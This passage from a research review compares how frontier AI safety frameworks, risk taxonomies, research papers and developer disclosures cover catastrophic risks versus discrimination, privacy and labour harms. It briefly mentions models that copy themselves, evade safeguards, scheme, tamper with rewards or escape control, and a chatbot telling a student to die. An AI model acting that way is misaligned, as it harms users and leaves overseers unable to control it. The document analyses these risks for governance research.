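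Lowering the severity threshold would not be enough to bring the hiring tool under OpenAI's framework, because the harm would still have to be new. OpenAI counts a change in scale or cost as new, so someone could reasonably argue that one model ranking applicants for thousands of employers differs from a thousand prejudiced managers. But the harm would also have to be immediate or irreparable, and people who suffer discrimination can sometimes get a remedy.

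The other rights and labour harms are excluded for different reasons. Widespread job losses could cost workers hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be severe enough if OpenAI counts lost pay as damage, but the losses would probably build up over years, and governments could respond with benefits and retraining. Using face recognition to track minorities is not a new harm, because states were already doing it before 2021. The criteria don't cover harms to data workers, because all five are about what a finished model can do.

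The criteria also leave OpenAI room for judgement. It says it tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". If the consequences are hard to predict, nobody has traced a definite path from the capability to thousands of deaths. OpenAI may be right to track it anyway, since faster progress could leave the company unable to spot new dangers in time. Still, OpenAI is reading "plausible" more generously here than it is likely to for a harm outside the usual list. Other companies may take the same approach, because OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the five criteria.

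### How persuasion left the list

Persuasion is the clearest case of a harm to society that a frontier framework once covered and later dropped. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of the Preparedness Framework and removed it in April 2025. The company said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which are tied to severe harm, and that many of the problems called for solutions across society.

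OpenAI said it would address persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also mentioned its support for a technical standard, and for state bills in Florida and California, that would help people trace the origin of AI-made content. These measures could help, but since April 2025 the framework has had no persuasion threshold that could hold back a release.

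Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the new version's clearer categories and its attention to newer dangers such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others worried about the changes.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers "harmful manipulation", a risk related to persuasion, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and CBRN risks. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it has not announced that persuasion now meets the five criteria. The company seems to have reintroduced manipulation because regulators expect it to address the subject. The announcement does not list discrimination, privacy or harm to workers among the areas covered.

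### Two companies that list discrimination

Most other frameworks have the same gap. In *Whose Safety?*, a paper on how AI safety research treats racism against Black people, Silva (2026) reports that frontier frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold that requires a company to act when a model works worse for some racial groups, spreads stereotypes on a large scale or disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva adds that companies design these documents internally, without democratic debate or consulting the affected communities.

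Silva identifies two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use and gives discriminatory outcomes as an example.

NVIDIA's entry gets the top grade for the hiring tool because it names the harm and who must act, but its wording narrows the duty. "Unlawful" excludes unfair treatment that the law permits, and "at scale" could exclude a tool that only one small employer uses. Silva describes no comparable review at Cohere, so the evidence supports no grade above "category only" for Cohere.

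Much of a typical frontier framework is about malicious users and systems that act against their makers. Neither category covers an employer who installs a hiring tool in good faith, if the tool works as its designers intended. A framework that also includes ordinary use, as Cohere's phrase does, can cover that case.

These two cases suggest that discrimination can fit an if-then rule, since NVIDIA's version has both a condition and a response. This weakens one possible defence of the other frameworks.

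### Weak cover of catastrophic risk

The frameworks also cover their own subject unevenly. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported the scores with quotations. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

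Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached 54%. On identifying risks, which includes classifying those already known, the median was 16%, and such a company would have reached 47%. These scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appears in the text, so their scores don't measure whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Because they define frameworks as policies for managing catastrophic risk, a high score does not mean that a company covers a wide range of harms. Cohere, for example, scored lowest, although it is one of the two companies that Silva says include discrimination.

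Loss of control was one of the weakest areas. Stelling and colleagues found that companies usually described open research questions instead of measures they would take. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is unusually concrete. In its 2026 text, Anthropic describes catastrophic risk in general terms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and covers statutory definitions in separate documents.

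OpenAI's text has a similar weakness on loss of control. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. At the High level of AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls, even though its explanation of the Critical level in that category warns that people could lose control of the system. OpenAI does list a wider requirement as a "potential response" to models that can act alone for long periods. It would require a report on safeguards against misalignment for a model at the High level in any tracked category.

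The company has started to address this. In August 2026 it said it needed to go beyond the current framework, with stronger monitoring, alignment work and security throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of this kind of training, and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practice. These plans would strengthen coverage of loss of control, but they don't address rights and labour harms.

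Frontier frameworks treat nuclear weapons and cyberattacks less consistently than the usual lists of risks suggest. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked categories in 2025. It argued that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that the subject can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. It still expects nuclear risks to be more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research. Anthropic has no separate threshold for nuclear or radiological risks. It also has none for cyberattacks, though OpenAI considered Astra's skill at them serious enough to slow its own training.

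### What the companies' other policies require

Both companies respond to criticism of these omissions by pointing to their other work. OpenAI says that its wider safety efforts address many harms that fall short of its definition of severe, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic says that it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from a framework that a company ignores bias, but it is less convincing on who has to act when a model turns out to be biased.

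In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results for each tracked category with every major release, along with its reasons for going ahead. It makes no such promise for bias or privacy. If a system card reported a bad result on either, the framework would not require OpenAI to refer that result to the Safety Advisory Group or delay a release.

A usage policy mainly binds customers. It works fairly well against state surveillance, because a developer can forbid it and close the account of an agency that breaks the rule. It works less well for the hiring tool, because the employer may not know that the tool ranks women lower. An employer who replaces staff with AI may be using the product as the developer intended. Customers did not cause what happened to the data workers, whom the developer or its contractors hired.

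A document on model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, could cover the hiring tool by requiring models to treat equally qualified applicants alike. However, the Preparedness Framework does not link a model's failure to follow such a rule to a decision about release.

In its frontier safety framework, Anthropic says that to guard against biological and chemical weapons, developers will probably need to restrict what a model does or quickly detect and act on violations of the usage policy. It says they should also make a strong case that users cannot reliably get around these measures, and it expects to meet that standard itself. The framework sets no equivalent standard for enforcing Anthropic's usage policy against discrimination or surveillance.

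## Counts across published taxonomies and research papers

Reading a few texts closely can show that an omission exists, but not how common it is. The best source for counting omissions is the repository of AI risk taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues started in 2024. In its first version, 10 of 41 taxonomies covered discrimination but no catastrophic risk, 13 covered a catastrophic risk but not discrimination, and 16 covered both. Studies of research papers report a wider divide between ethics and safety, partly because of how they define "safety".

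### How many taxonomies cover both sets of harms

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched for English-language documents that classify the risks of AI in general. They read 91 in full, kept 43, copied out every risk category and sorted the categories into 23 subdomains. Two of the 43 documents contained no risks they could sort, which leaves 41.

Counts for narrow subdomains measure coverage of loss of control and mass-casualty misuse better than counts for broad domains. The broad counts look similar, with discrimination and toxicity in 71% of the documents and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in 76%. But the safety domain includes ordinary unreliability and opaque decisions, and 11 of its 31 documents qualify only because they mention one of those.

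| Subdomain | Documents (of 41) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 26 | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 22 | 54% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 19 | 46% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 8 | 20% |

Slattery and colleagues also published a table with a row for each document and a column for each subdomain, so anyone can count how often the two sets of harms appear together. The count below records whether each document lists discrimination and whether it lists at least one of the other three subdomains in the table above, which together stand for catastrophic risk. The taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, for example, has a mark for discrimination and none for the other three. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy has marks for discrimination and, apparently because of its entry on malicious code, for weapons, so it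 counts as covering both.

| What the list covers | First review (41 documents) | April 2025 version (63 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, no catastrophic risk | 10 | 11 |
| Catastrophic risk, no discrimination | 13 | 18 |
| Both | 16 | 29 |
| Neither | 2 | 5 |

In the first review, 10 of the 26 lists that included discrimination (38%) included no catastrophic risk, and 13 of the 29 lists that included a catastrophic risk (45%) left out discrimination. Both omissions are common, but most lists that included one kind of risk also included the other.

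There is also only weak evidence that lists covering one set of harms tend to omit the other. Catastrophic risk appears in 71% of the 41 lists, including 16 of the 26 that cover discrimination and 13 of the 15 that don't. If covering discrimination made no difference, those counts would be about 18 and 11. With so few lists, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Some of the omissions occur because the lists are short. The average list covers just under 8 of the 23 subdomains, or 34%. Lists that cover both sets of harms average 10.4 subdomains, while lists that cover only one average 6.4.

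The result changes under a stricter test that excludes the weapons subdomain. That subdomain includes malware, so a document marked there may not consider a novice making a pathogen. Of the 26 lists that include discrimination, only 11 mention AI pursuing its own goals or having dangerous capabilities, and the other 15 (58%) mention neither. This fits the pattern in the four ethics taxonomies, which omitted loss of control more completely than misuse. The count of 11 may be too high, because the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals also includes systems that only conflict with ethical standards.

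A stricter test weakens the other half of the claim. Discrimination is only one of the rights and labour harms, and 6 of the 13 lists that omit it cover privacy, employment or the subdomain that combines surveillance with disinformation. One of the six comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group outside the safety camp. Only seven lists include a catastrophic risk but no rights or labour harms. One of these is a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which Google DeepMind led with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers only weapons and dangerous capabilities, much like the frontier frameworks that companies later wrote.

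Slattery and colleagues excluded any document about a single category of risk, such as one that only classifies unfair decisions. Those are the most one-sided lists, so leaving them out probably makes taxonomies look broader than they are. They also note that the most influential AI companies are largely missing, apart from Google DeepMind and ByteDance, so the repository is a better test of the claim about ethics taxonomies than of the claim about frontier frameworks. It doesn't label documents as ethics or safety, so the count can't show which tradition the one-sided lists come from. The team also did not extract and code the risks in duplicate, or test whether outsiders would sort them in the same way.

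Documents added to the repository later are less one-sided. Of the 22 added between the first review and April 2025, 13 cover both sets of harms and only one, from IBM, covers discrimination but no catastrophic risk. Newer lists may be broader, but experts also recommended these documents to the team and may prefer broad ones.

Several of the nine documents that the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025 concentrate on catastrophic risk. One, by Chin, classifies six dangers: CBRN threats, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Another, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Slattery and colleagues report that the average document still covers 8 subdomains, now out of 24 because they added one for harms that arise when several AI systems interact.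 Only 7% of documents mention that kind of harm, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

### Three collections of research papers

Taxonomies list what their creators think could go wrong, while research papers show what researchers spend their time on. Three recent studies compare large numbers of ethics and safety papers, but they use the word "safety" in different ways.

| Study | Papers | What counts as safety | Who or what sorted the papers |
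|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Robustness and interpretability as well as alignment and catastrophic risk | Keywords and a language model |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555, up to July 2025 | An earlier collection of safety papers, plus work from 35 labs and individual researchers | The source of each paper |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | A language model reading titles and abstracts |

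Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers. They narrowed these to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers whose main contribution was in neither field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES as their ethics collection. They had no equivalent safety conference to use, so they built a safety collection of 1,780 papers that includes preprints from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

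Silva and co-author Serena Oduro collected every main-track paper from ten conferences. A language model sorted them into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. A more detailed second check left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

The two studies cover enough of the same conferences to compare their labels directly. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own data and checked whether the labels matched. They classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics. Of the safety papers, they classified only 27% as safety, 32% as general machine learning, 31% as reliability research and 10% as ethics.

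So researchers largely agree on which papers belong to ethics but differ on which belong to safety. For example, a paper on making a vision system cope with blurred images isn't about loss of control, but it counts as safety under the wide definition and as reliability under the narrow one. Agreement also varied by conference. At FAccT, 97% of the matched papers remained in one of the two fields, compared with 37% at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

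### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the collection and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The separation between the two fields was significantly lower when they shuffled the researchers' field labels at random, and also when they rewired the connections between researchers.

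The figure is hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, and they define exclusivity by keywords. A pure safety author has no paper that matches an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none that matches a safety keyword. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share a paper, because every paper in the collection matches at least one keyword and would disqualify one of them. The 17% of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve people whose papers match both kinds of keyword, and whom the calculation has placed in one group or the other.

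The comparison is also partly circular, because authors get their labels from their papers, and two people who have only published together automatically have the same label. Random shuffling breaks that connection, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison.

The keywords also add noise. The safety list includes everyday words such as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validating a method can count as mixed. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the false positive rate was 41% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. The language model then removed irrelevant papers, and two human annotators agreed closely with its decisions. But the keywords still determined whether each remaining paper counted as safety, ethics or mixed.

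The other headline result is about how few people connect the two fields. The version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers. The detailed results instead show that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random, the share is still 86.4%. A few prolific authors therefore connect researchers throughout this network, and their share of the routes between safety and ethics is barely higher than chance would produce.

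A third measure in the same study supports a real but modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. Within five steps through shared co-authors, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so ethics researchers are slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between the two kinds of pair is no longer statistically significant.

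None of this shows what a taxonomy contains. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, and that people can exchange ideas without writing together. Reading the other field's work doesn't guarantee broad coverage, as the AIAAIC taxonomy's near-term focus showed. Collaboration doesn't guarantee it either. Kasirzadeh, who signed both sides' statements in 2023, co-authored DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, which has no category for loss of control.

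Co-authorship can support a weaker inference, which is that if safety and ethics researchers seldom work together, fewer drafts are read by someone likely to notice a missing heading. None of these studies compares lists by mixed teams with lists by teams from one field, which would be needed to find out whether this matters.

### How often each field discusses the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to the content of papers. They distinguish four ways in which researchers can respond to the divide:

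- **Radical confrontation:** they attack the other field's assumptions or legitimacy.
- **Disengagement:** they don't address the other field's arguments.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** they set the two agendas side by side and avoid the disagreements between them.
- **Critical bridging:** they address the disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together.

To apply these labels, they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read the papers and give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper engaged with the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. For example, they labeled a paper with high engagement and low integration "confrontation".

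Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total. The remaining 163 comprised 72 cases of coexistence, 59 of bridging and 32 of confrontation. Only 1.5% of ethics papers confronted the other field, but that was about four times the rate among safety papers. Most papers never mentioned the other field (75% in ethics and 60% in safety).

Some of the 95% of papers scored as disengaged may still cover the other field's harms, because the model was instructed not to count overlap in subject matter as engagement. A paper that tested a chatbot for both racial bias and help with weapons would still be disengaged if it didn't discuss what safety or ethics researchers had argued. The definition of disengagement also includes the phrase "deliberate refusal", which the scores can't detect. Someone who writes about a better way to explain credit decisions may have no reason to bring up loss of control.

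There is also no baseline. Most scientific papers deal with one narrow problem and say little about neighbouring fields, so a similar exercise on robotics and computer vision, for instance, might also produce a very high figure. The labels are moderately reliable. When researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the later scores are less independent.

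A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the 163 other papers. It classed 71% as endorsements, 26% as qualified and only 1.4% as outright rejections. Even in the papers most concerned with the divide, few positions are denials that a risk is real or that a remedy is useful. This suggests that researchers leave risks out more often because they are working on something else than because they have considered and dismissed them.

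### Which risks appear on only one side

The study's comparison of subjects is the part most relevant to the double claim. One of the researchers read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories from detailed lists of risks and remedies. The ethics list had 60 kinds of risk and the safety list had 56. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used these categories and a comparison of word frequencies to separate shared concerns from those found almost entirely in one field.

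| Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|
| Racial disparity and injustice | Catastrophic risk | Models that nobody can explain |
| Face recognition | Models that develop objectives of their own during training | Unreliable benchmarks |
| No way to challenge an automated decision | AI agents that improve themselves | Weak governance |
| Management of workers by algorithm | Collusion between AI agents | Missing records of training data |
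| Data collection without consent | Tampering with an agent's reward signal | Malicious use |

Of the results on research papers, this one fits the double claim best. Entries in the ethics column resemble the harms that frontier frameworks omit, and most entries in the safety column are ways people could lose control of a system. Malicious use appears in both columns, which again matches the four ethics taxonomies.

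Ethics and safety researchers can list the same topic but study different questions within it. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is accountable when something goes wrong, while safety researchers focus on whether systems stay reliable throughout their lifecycle. Under malicious use, the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite cover jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), poisoned training data, deepfakes and unethical commands to robots, which are only distantly related to mass-casualty weapons.

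One person also assigned the categories by reading abstracts, and no second annotator checked them. The ethics collection consists entirely of FAccT and AIES papers, so it misses fairness research at machine learning conferences. Silva and Oduro found 66% of ethics papers at such conferences, counting language-processing conferences. A fairness specialist who publishes at NeurIPS may well share more subjects with safety researchers than a legal scholar at FAccT does, so the division in the table could be wider than the one across the whole field.

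The gap between safety and ethics papers may be narrowing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the text of the two collections year by year and found that the collections became more alike, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools, which make all papers sound more similar, could account for some of the recent change.

### Harm to people in safety papers

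Silva and Oduro used a model to check whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. They found such a mention in 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11%) and 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics papers (78%). Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but the share that mentioned harm to people hardly changed.

Some of this contrast arises because the study's codebook doesn't count catastrophic risk alone, or generic "harmful content", as harm to people. An abstract that warned only of an AI-designed pandemic would not qualify, even though pandemics kill people. The 11% measures attention to the social harms that ethics researchers study, and the double claim predicts that this attention will be low. The other 89% of safety papers may still address other harms to people.

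Many safety papers are too technical to mention harm to people. Only 2% of papers on interpretability, which examines how models work internally, mention it, compared with 46% of papers on auditing and third-party evaluation. As evidence, 94% of safety papers use automated measurements and about 1% use data from human participants. Among ethics papers, 69% use automated measurements and 10% use data from human participants.

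The contrast is starker for race. Eight safety papers mention it, compared with 442 ethics papers, or about 10% of the ethics papers. Six of the eight mention it only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. But under the classification rules, most research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem for frontier models. This made a low safety count likely from the start, as Silva and Oduro partly concede.

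To get around this, they added measures that they describe as independent of the label. One of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, still depends on which papers the model labeled as safety. Two others are more reliable. Of the 254 papers in which race is a main or substantial topic, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the papers in the collection. Only three of the 254 use safety vocabulary to describe racial harm. Even papers on harm caused by safeguards, such as toxicity filters that disadvantage speakers of African American English, rarely use it.

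The safety class includes 91 papers on harmfulness and trustworthiness tests. That topic's definition explicitly covers biased and unfair outputs, so papers on race could have been included. However, none of the 91 makes race a central or substantial subject, at least in its abstract.

The whole study is limited by its reliance on abstracts, because a paper can discuss race in its results without mentioning it in its abstract. Otherwise, the classification is reasonably reliable. When a second language model repeated the coding, agreement was 0.70 on harm to people and 0.91 on naming Black communities, on the same scale from chance to perfect. Agreement was lower, at 0.46, on which papers to keep as ethics or safety papers.

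The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, keeping pace with the growth of the conferences, so these omissions have not come with a decline in ethics research. Safety papers increased faster and overtook ethics papers in 2025.

### Why only 28 safety papers are about catastrophic risk by name

One result is awkward for anyone who assumes that safety researchers spend their time on catastrophe. Silva and Oduro sorted the 2,182 safety papers by main topic and found only 28 on four of the subjects most closely tied to catastrophic risk:

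- 14 on scheming and deception, in which a model hides what it is doing or aiming at;
- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities;
- 2 on control, which means limiting the damage that a model could do if it worked against its operators;
- 1 on biological risk.

That is 1.3% of the total. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72%.

The figure is low partly because each paper counts under one main topic. A paper that examines a model's internal workings for signs of deception may be counted under interpretability, and one that tries to extract weapons instructions from a chatbot is counted under red-teaming. Adding alignment training, methods for supervising highly capable systems and theoretical work on AI agents, which all bear on loss of control, would raise the count by 548 papers, a quarter of the safety class. But that would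 be an overcount, because much alignment training only aims to make chatbots more polite or less likely to produce offensive text. The true share of papers motivated by loss of control is between the two figures, and titles and abstracts alone are unlikely to show where.

The choice of publications matters more for biological risk. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, industry reports and preprints, where much new safety research appears. Tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen require specialist knowledge, and their details can be dangerous to publish. A developer may therefore run such tests before every major release without publishing a conference paper.

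Silva and Oduro deliberately took their definition of safety from frontier frameworks, but the 28 papers they found under it bear little resemblance to the frameworks' lists. Biological weapons are near the top of every list that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, but they are the main topic of only one paper in 69,290. Counts of conference papers are therefore weak evidence of what frontier frameworks cover, and a company's list of catastrophic risks is an equally poor guide to what most safety researchers work on.

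## What developers report, what goes wrong, and what tests find

Developers can test for harms that their frontier frameworks leave out and publish the results elsewhere. They often do this for offensive content and, in less detail, for bias, but only 8% of the reports they publish with new models cover the people who label and moderate data. Developers also take precautions at different times. In 2026 Anthropic restricted one model because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI shelved one of its own after alignment tests. xAI limited its image tool only after it had produced an estimated two to three million sexualised pictures in under two weeks.

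### Social impacts in developers' own reports

Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, along with 248 later sources, most of them studies and leaderboards by outsiders. They scored each document from 0 to 3 on the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues designed for models without a particular use. A document scored 0 if it didn't cover the category, 1 if it included only a vague sentence such as "we check for bias", 2 if it gave a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to make sense of the result.

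Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Some of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues built the sample. They found outside work by searching for evaluations of each social impact, so a paper usually qualified because it reported a measurement, whereas a developer's report qualified because a model had come out. On the other hand, 0.77 may be too high for the reports that accompany a release. The study's quarterly figures for those 186 reports average only 0.56, which is less than one vague mention per category.

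The next table combines the quarterly averages into years, weighted by the number of models.

| Average score, 0 to 3 | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, first three quarters (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
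| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined. The yearly score fell between 2023 and 2024, then stayed level. The quarterly score rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, across 22 models, to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, so a few detailed system cards could account for the rise. The data end in autumn 2025 and can't show whether the rise continued with the models of 2026.

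Yearly averages also depend on which developers release models. If many small developers with thin documentation publish in the same quarter, the average falls even though nobody has cut back on reporting. Following one company over time avoids this problem and shows the decline more clearly. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for the latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

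The bias scores cover too few developers to show whether companies test more carefully for harms their frameworks list. Cohere, whose framework gives discriminatory outcomes as an example of harm, scored 1.83, while OpenAI averaged 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, and neither of their frameworks has a category for bias. But Google scored 2.0, and Silva does not name it among the companies that list discrimination.

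The gap on labour is much harder to dismiss. Only 15 of the 186 reports covered the conditions of people who label data or moderate content, and Anthropic and Meta both scored zero. When a developer doesn't report on bias, outsiders can often test for it by questioning the model and comparing its answers. But they can't find out how many labellers a company hired, in which countries or for what pay unless the company discloses it. Reuel and colleagues also found almost no outside work on the subject.

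To learn why some subjects get so little space, they interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said bias depends so much on context that no tests for it exist. Several interviewees said offensive content gets more attention because companies see it as a risk to their reputation and find it easier to measure.

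Ten interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, and few of the interviewees came from outside Europe and North America. But the explanation fits the scores. Environmental reporting was fairly detailed in 2022 and had nearly disappeared by 2025, so its decline can't be due to a lack of methods. For labour and privacy, where Reuel and colleagues say reliable methods are scarce, a developer may be willing to report but not know how.

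The scores measure how much detail a developer publishes about its tests, not how good the tests are, so they are evidence about what the public can check. A company could earn a 3 for describing a poor test thoroughly, or a 0 for careful work it didn't publish.

### What model cards mention and what goes wrong

Most AI models come from people and organisations that have no frontier framework. Many of these developers publish their models on Hugging Face with a model card, a short document about what the model does and where it may fail. Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 of these cards in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank.

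The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risk, many copied from other cards. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort these mentions into the seven areas of Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. They did the same with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports.

| Area | Mentions in model cards | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
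| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

When these developers write about risk at all, they write about bias most often. So frontier frameworks omit discrimination even though AI developers in general do write about it. Labour and the economy barely appear in model cards.

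The gap between incidents and mentions in the cards is largest for malicious use, which accounts for more than a fifth of incidents but only 4% of mentions. Most of these incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Some of the mentions are also too vague to act on. The card for one video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces", without saying who might be deceived or how. Developers of general tools may find malicious use hard to foresee because it depends on what users decide to do.

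The two columns show shares of a total, so they can't show that anyone worries too much or too little about a harm. A developer's card with one sentence on bias and nothing else would be 100% about discrimination. The shares also don't reflect severity. A deepfake scam that cost several people their savings and an image search that showed a Barbie doll as its first female chief executive each count as one case.

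### Harms that companies disclose to investors

System cards and model cards are mostly voluntary, but companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about their material risks and can face legal liability for misleading them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used SEC filings to check whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They gathered 18,229 filings by 328 companies and 9,001 incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event.

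One case shows how the matching works. In November 2024, a student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework, and it told the student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to classify the incident as toxic content, one of the 24 subdomains in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. They checked the model's work against a human coder's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors in a January 2024 filing that its AI work might lead to "harmful content", and it repeated the warning in February 2025. The researchers counted the incident as covered because the filings mentioned this type of risk both before and after it.

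That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Neither filing mentioned this kind of harm, so the incident counted as missed. Of the 1,901 incidents, half were missed, 44% were covered, and in another 5% the company disclosed the risk type only afterwards.

An incident can count as covered on the basis of very general wording. The sentence in Alphabet's filing also lists inaccuracies, discrimination, privacy and several other problems, so it would match incidents of all these kinds. Two language models checked a sample of 94 covered incidents, and one of them classified 43 as resting on general wording like this. Half is therefore a generous estimate of how much companies disclose.

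Companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as crashes, false answers and security holes, but of only 2% of social system harms (four of 169 incidents). Social system harms here are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power.

This category overlaps only partly with rights and labour harms. It includes state tracking of a minority, but not biased hiring tools or job losses. The share of incidents missed was between 55% and 64% for discrimination, privacy and employment, which is between the two extremes.

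The 98% figure for missed social system harms also depends on how finely the harms are divided. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched by seven broad areas instead of 24 subdomains, it fell to 58%, while the figure for system failures stayed at 33%. The finer division is more informative here because the broad areas group false chatbot answers with damage to the press, so a warning about the first would count as disclosure of the second.

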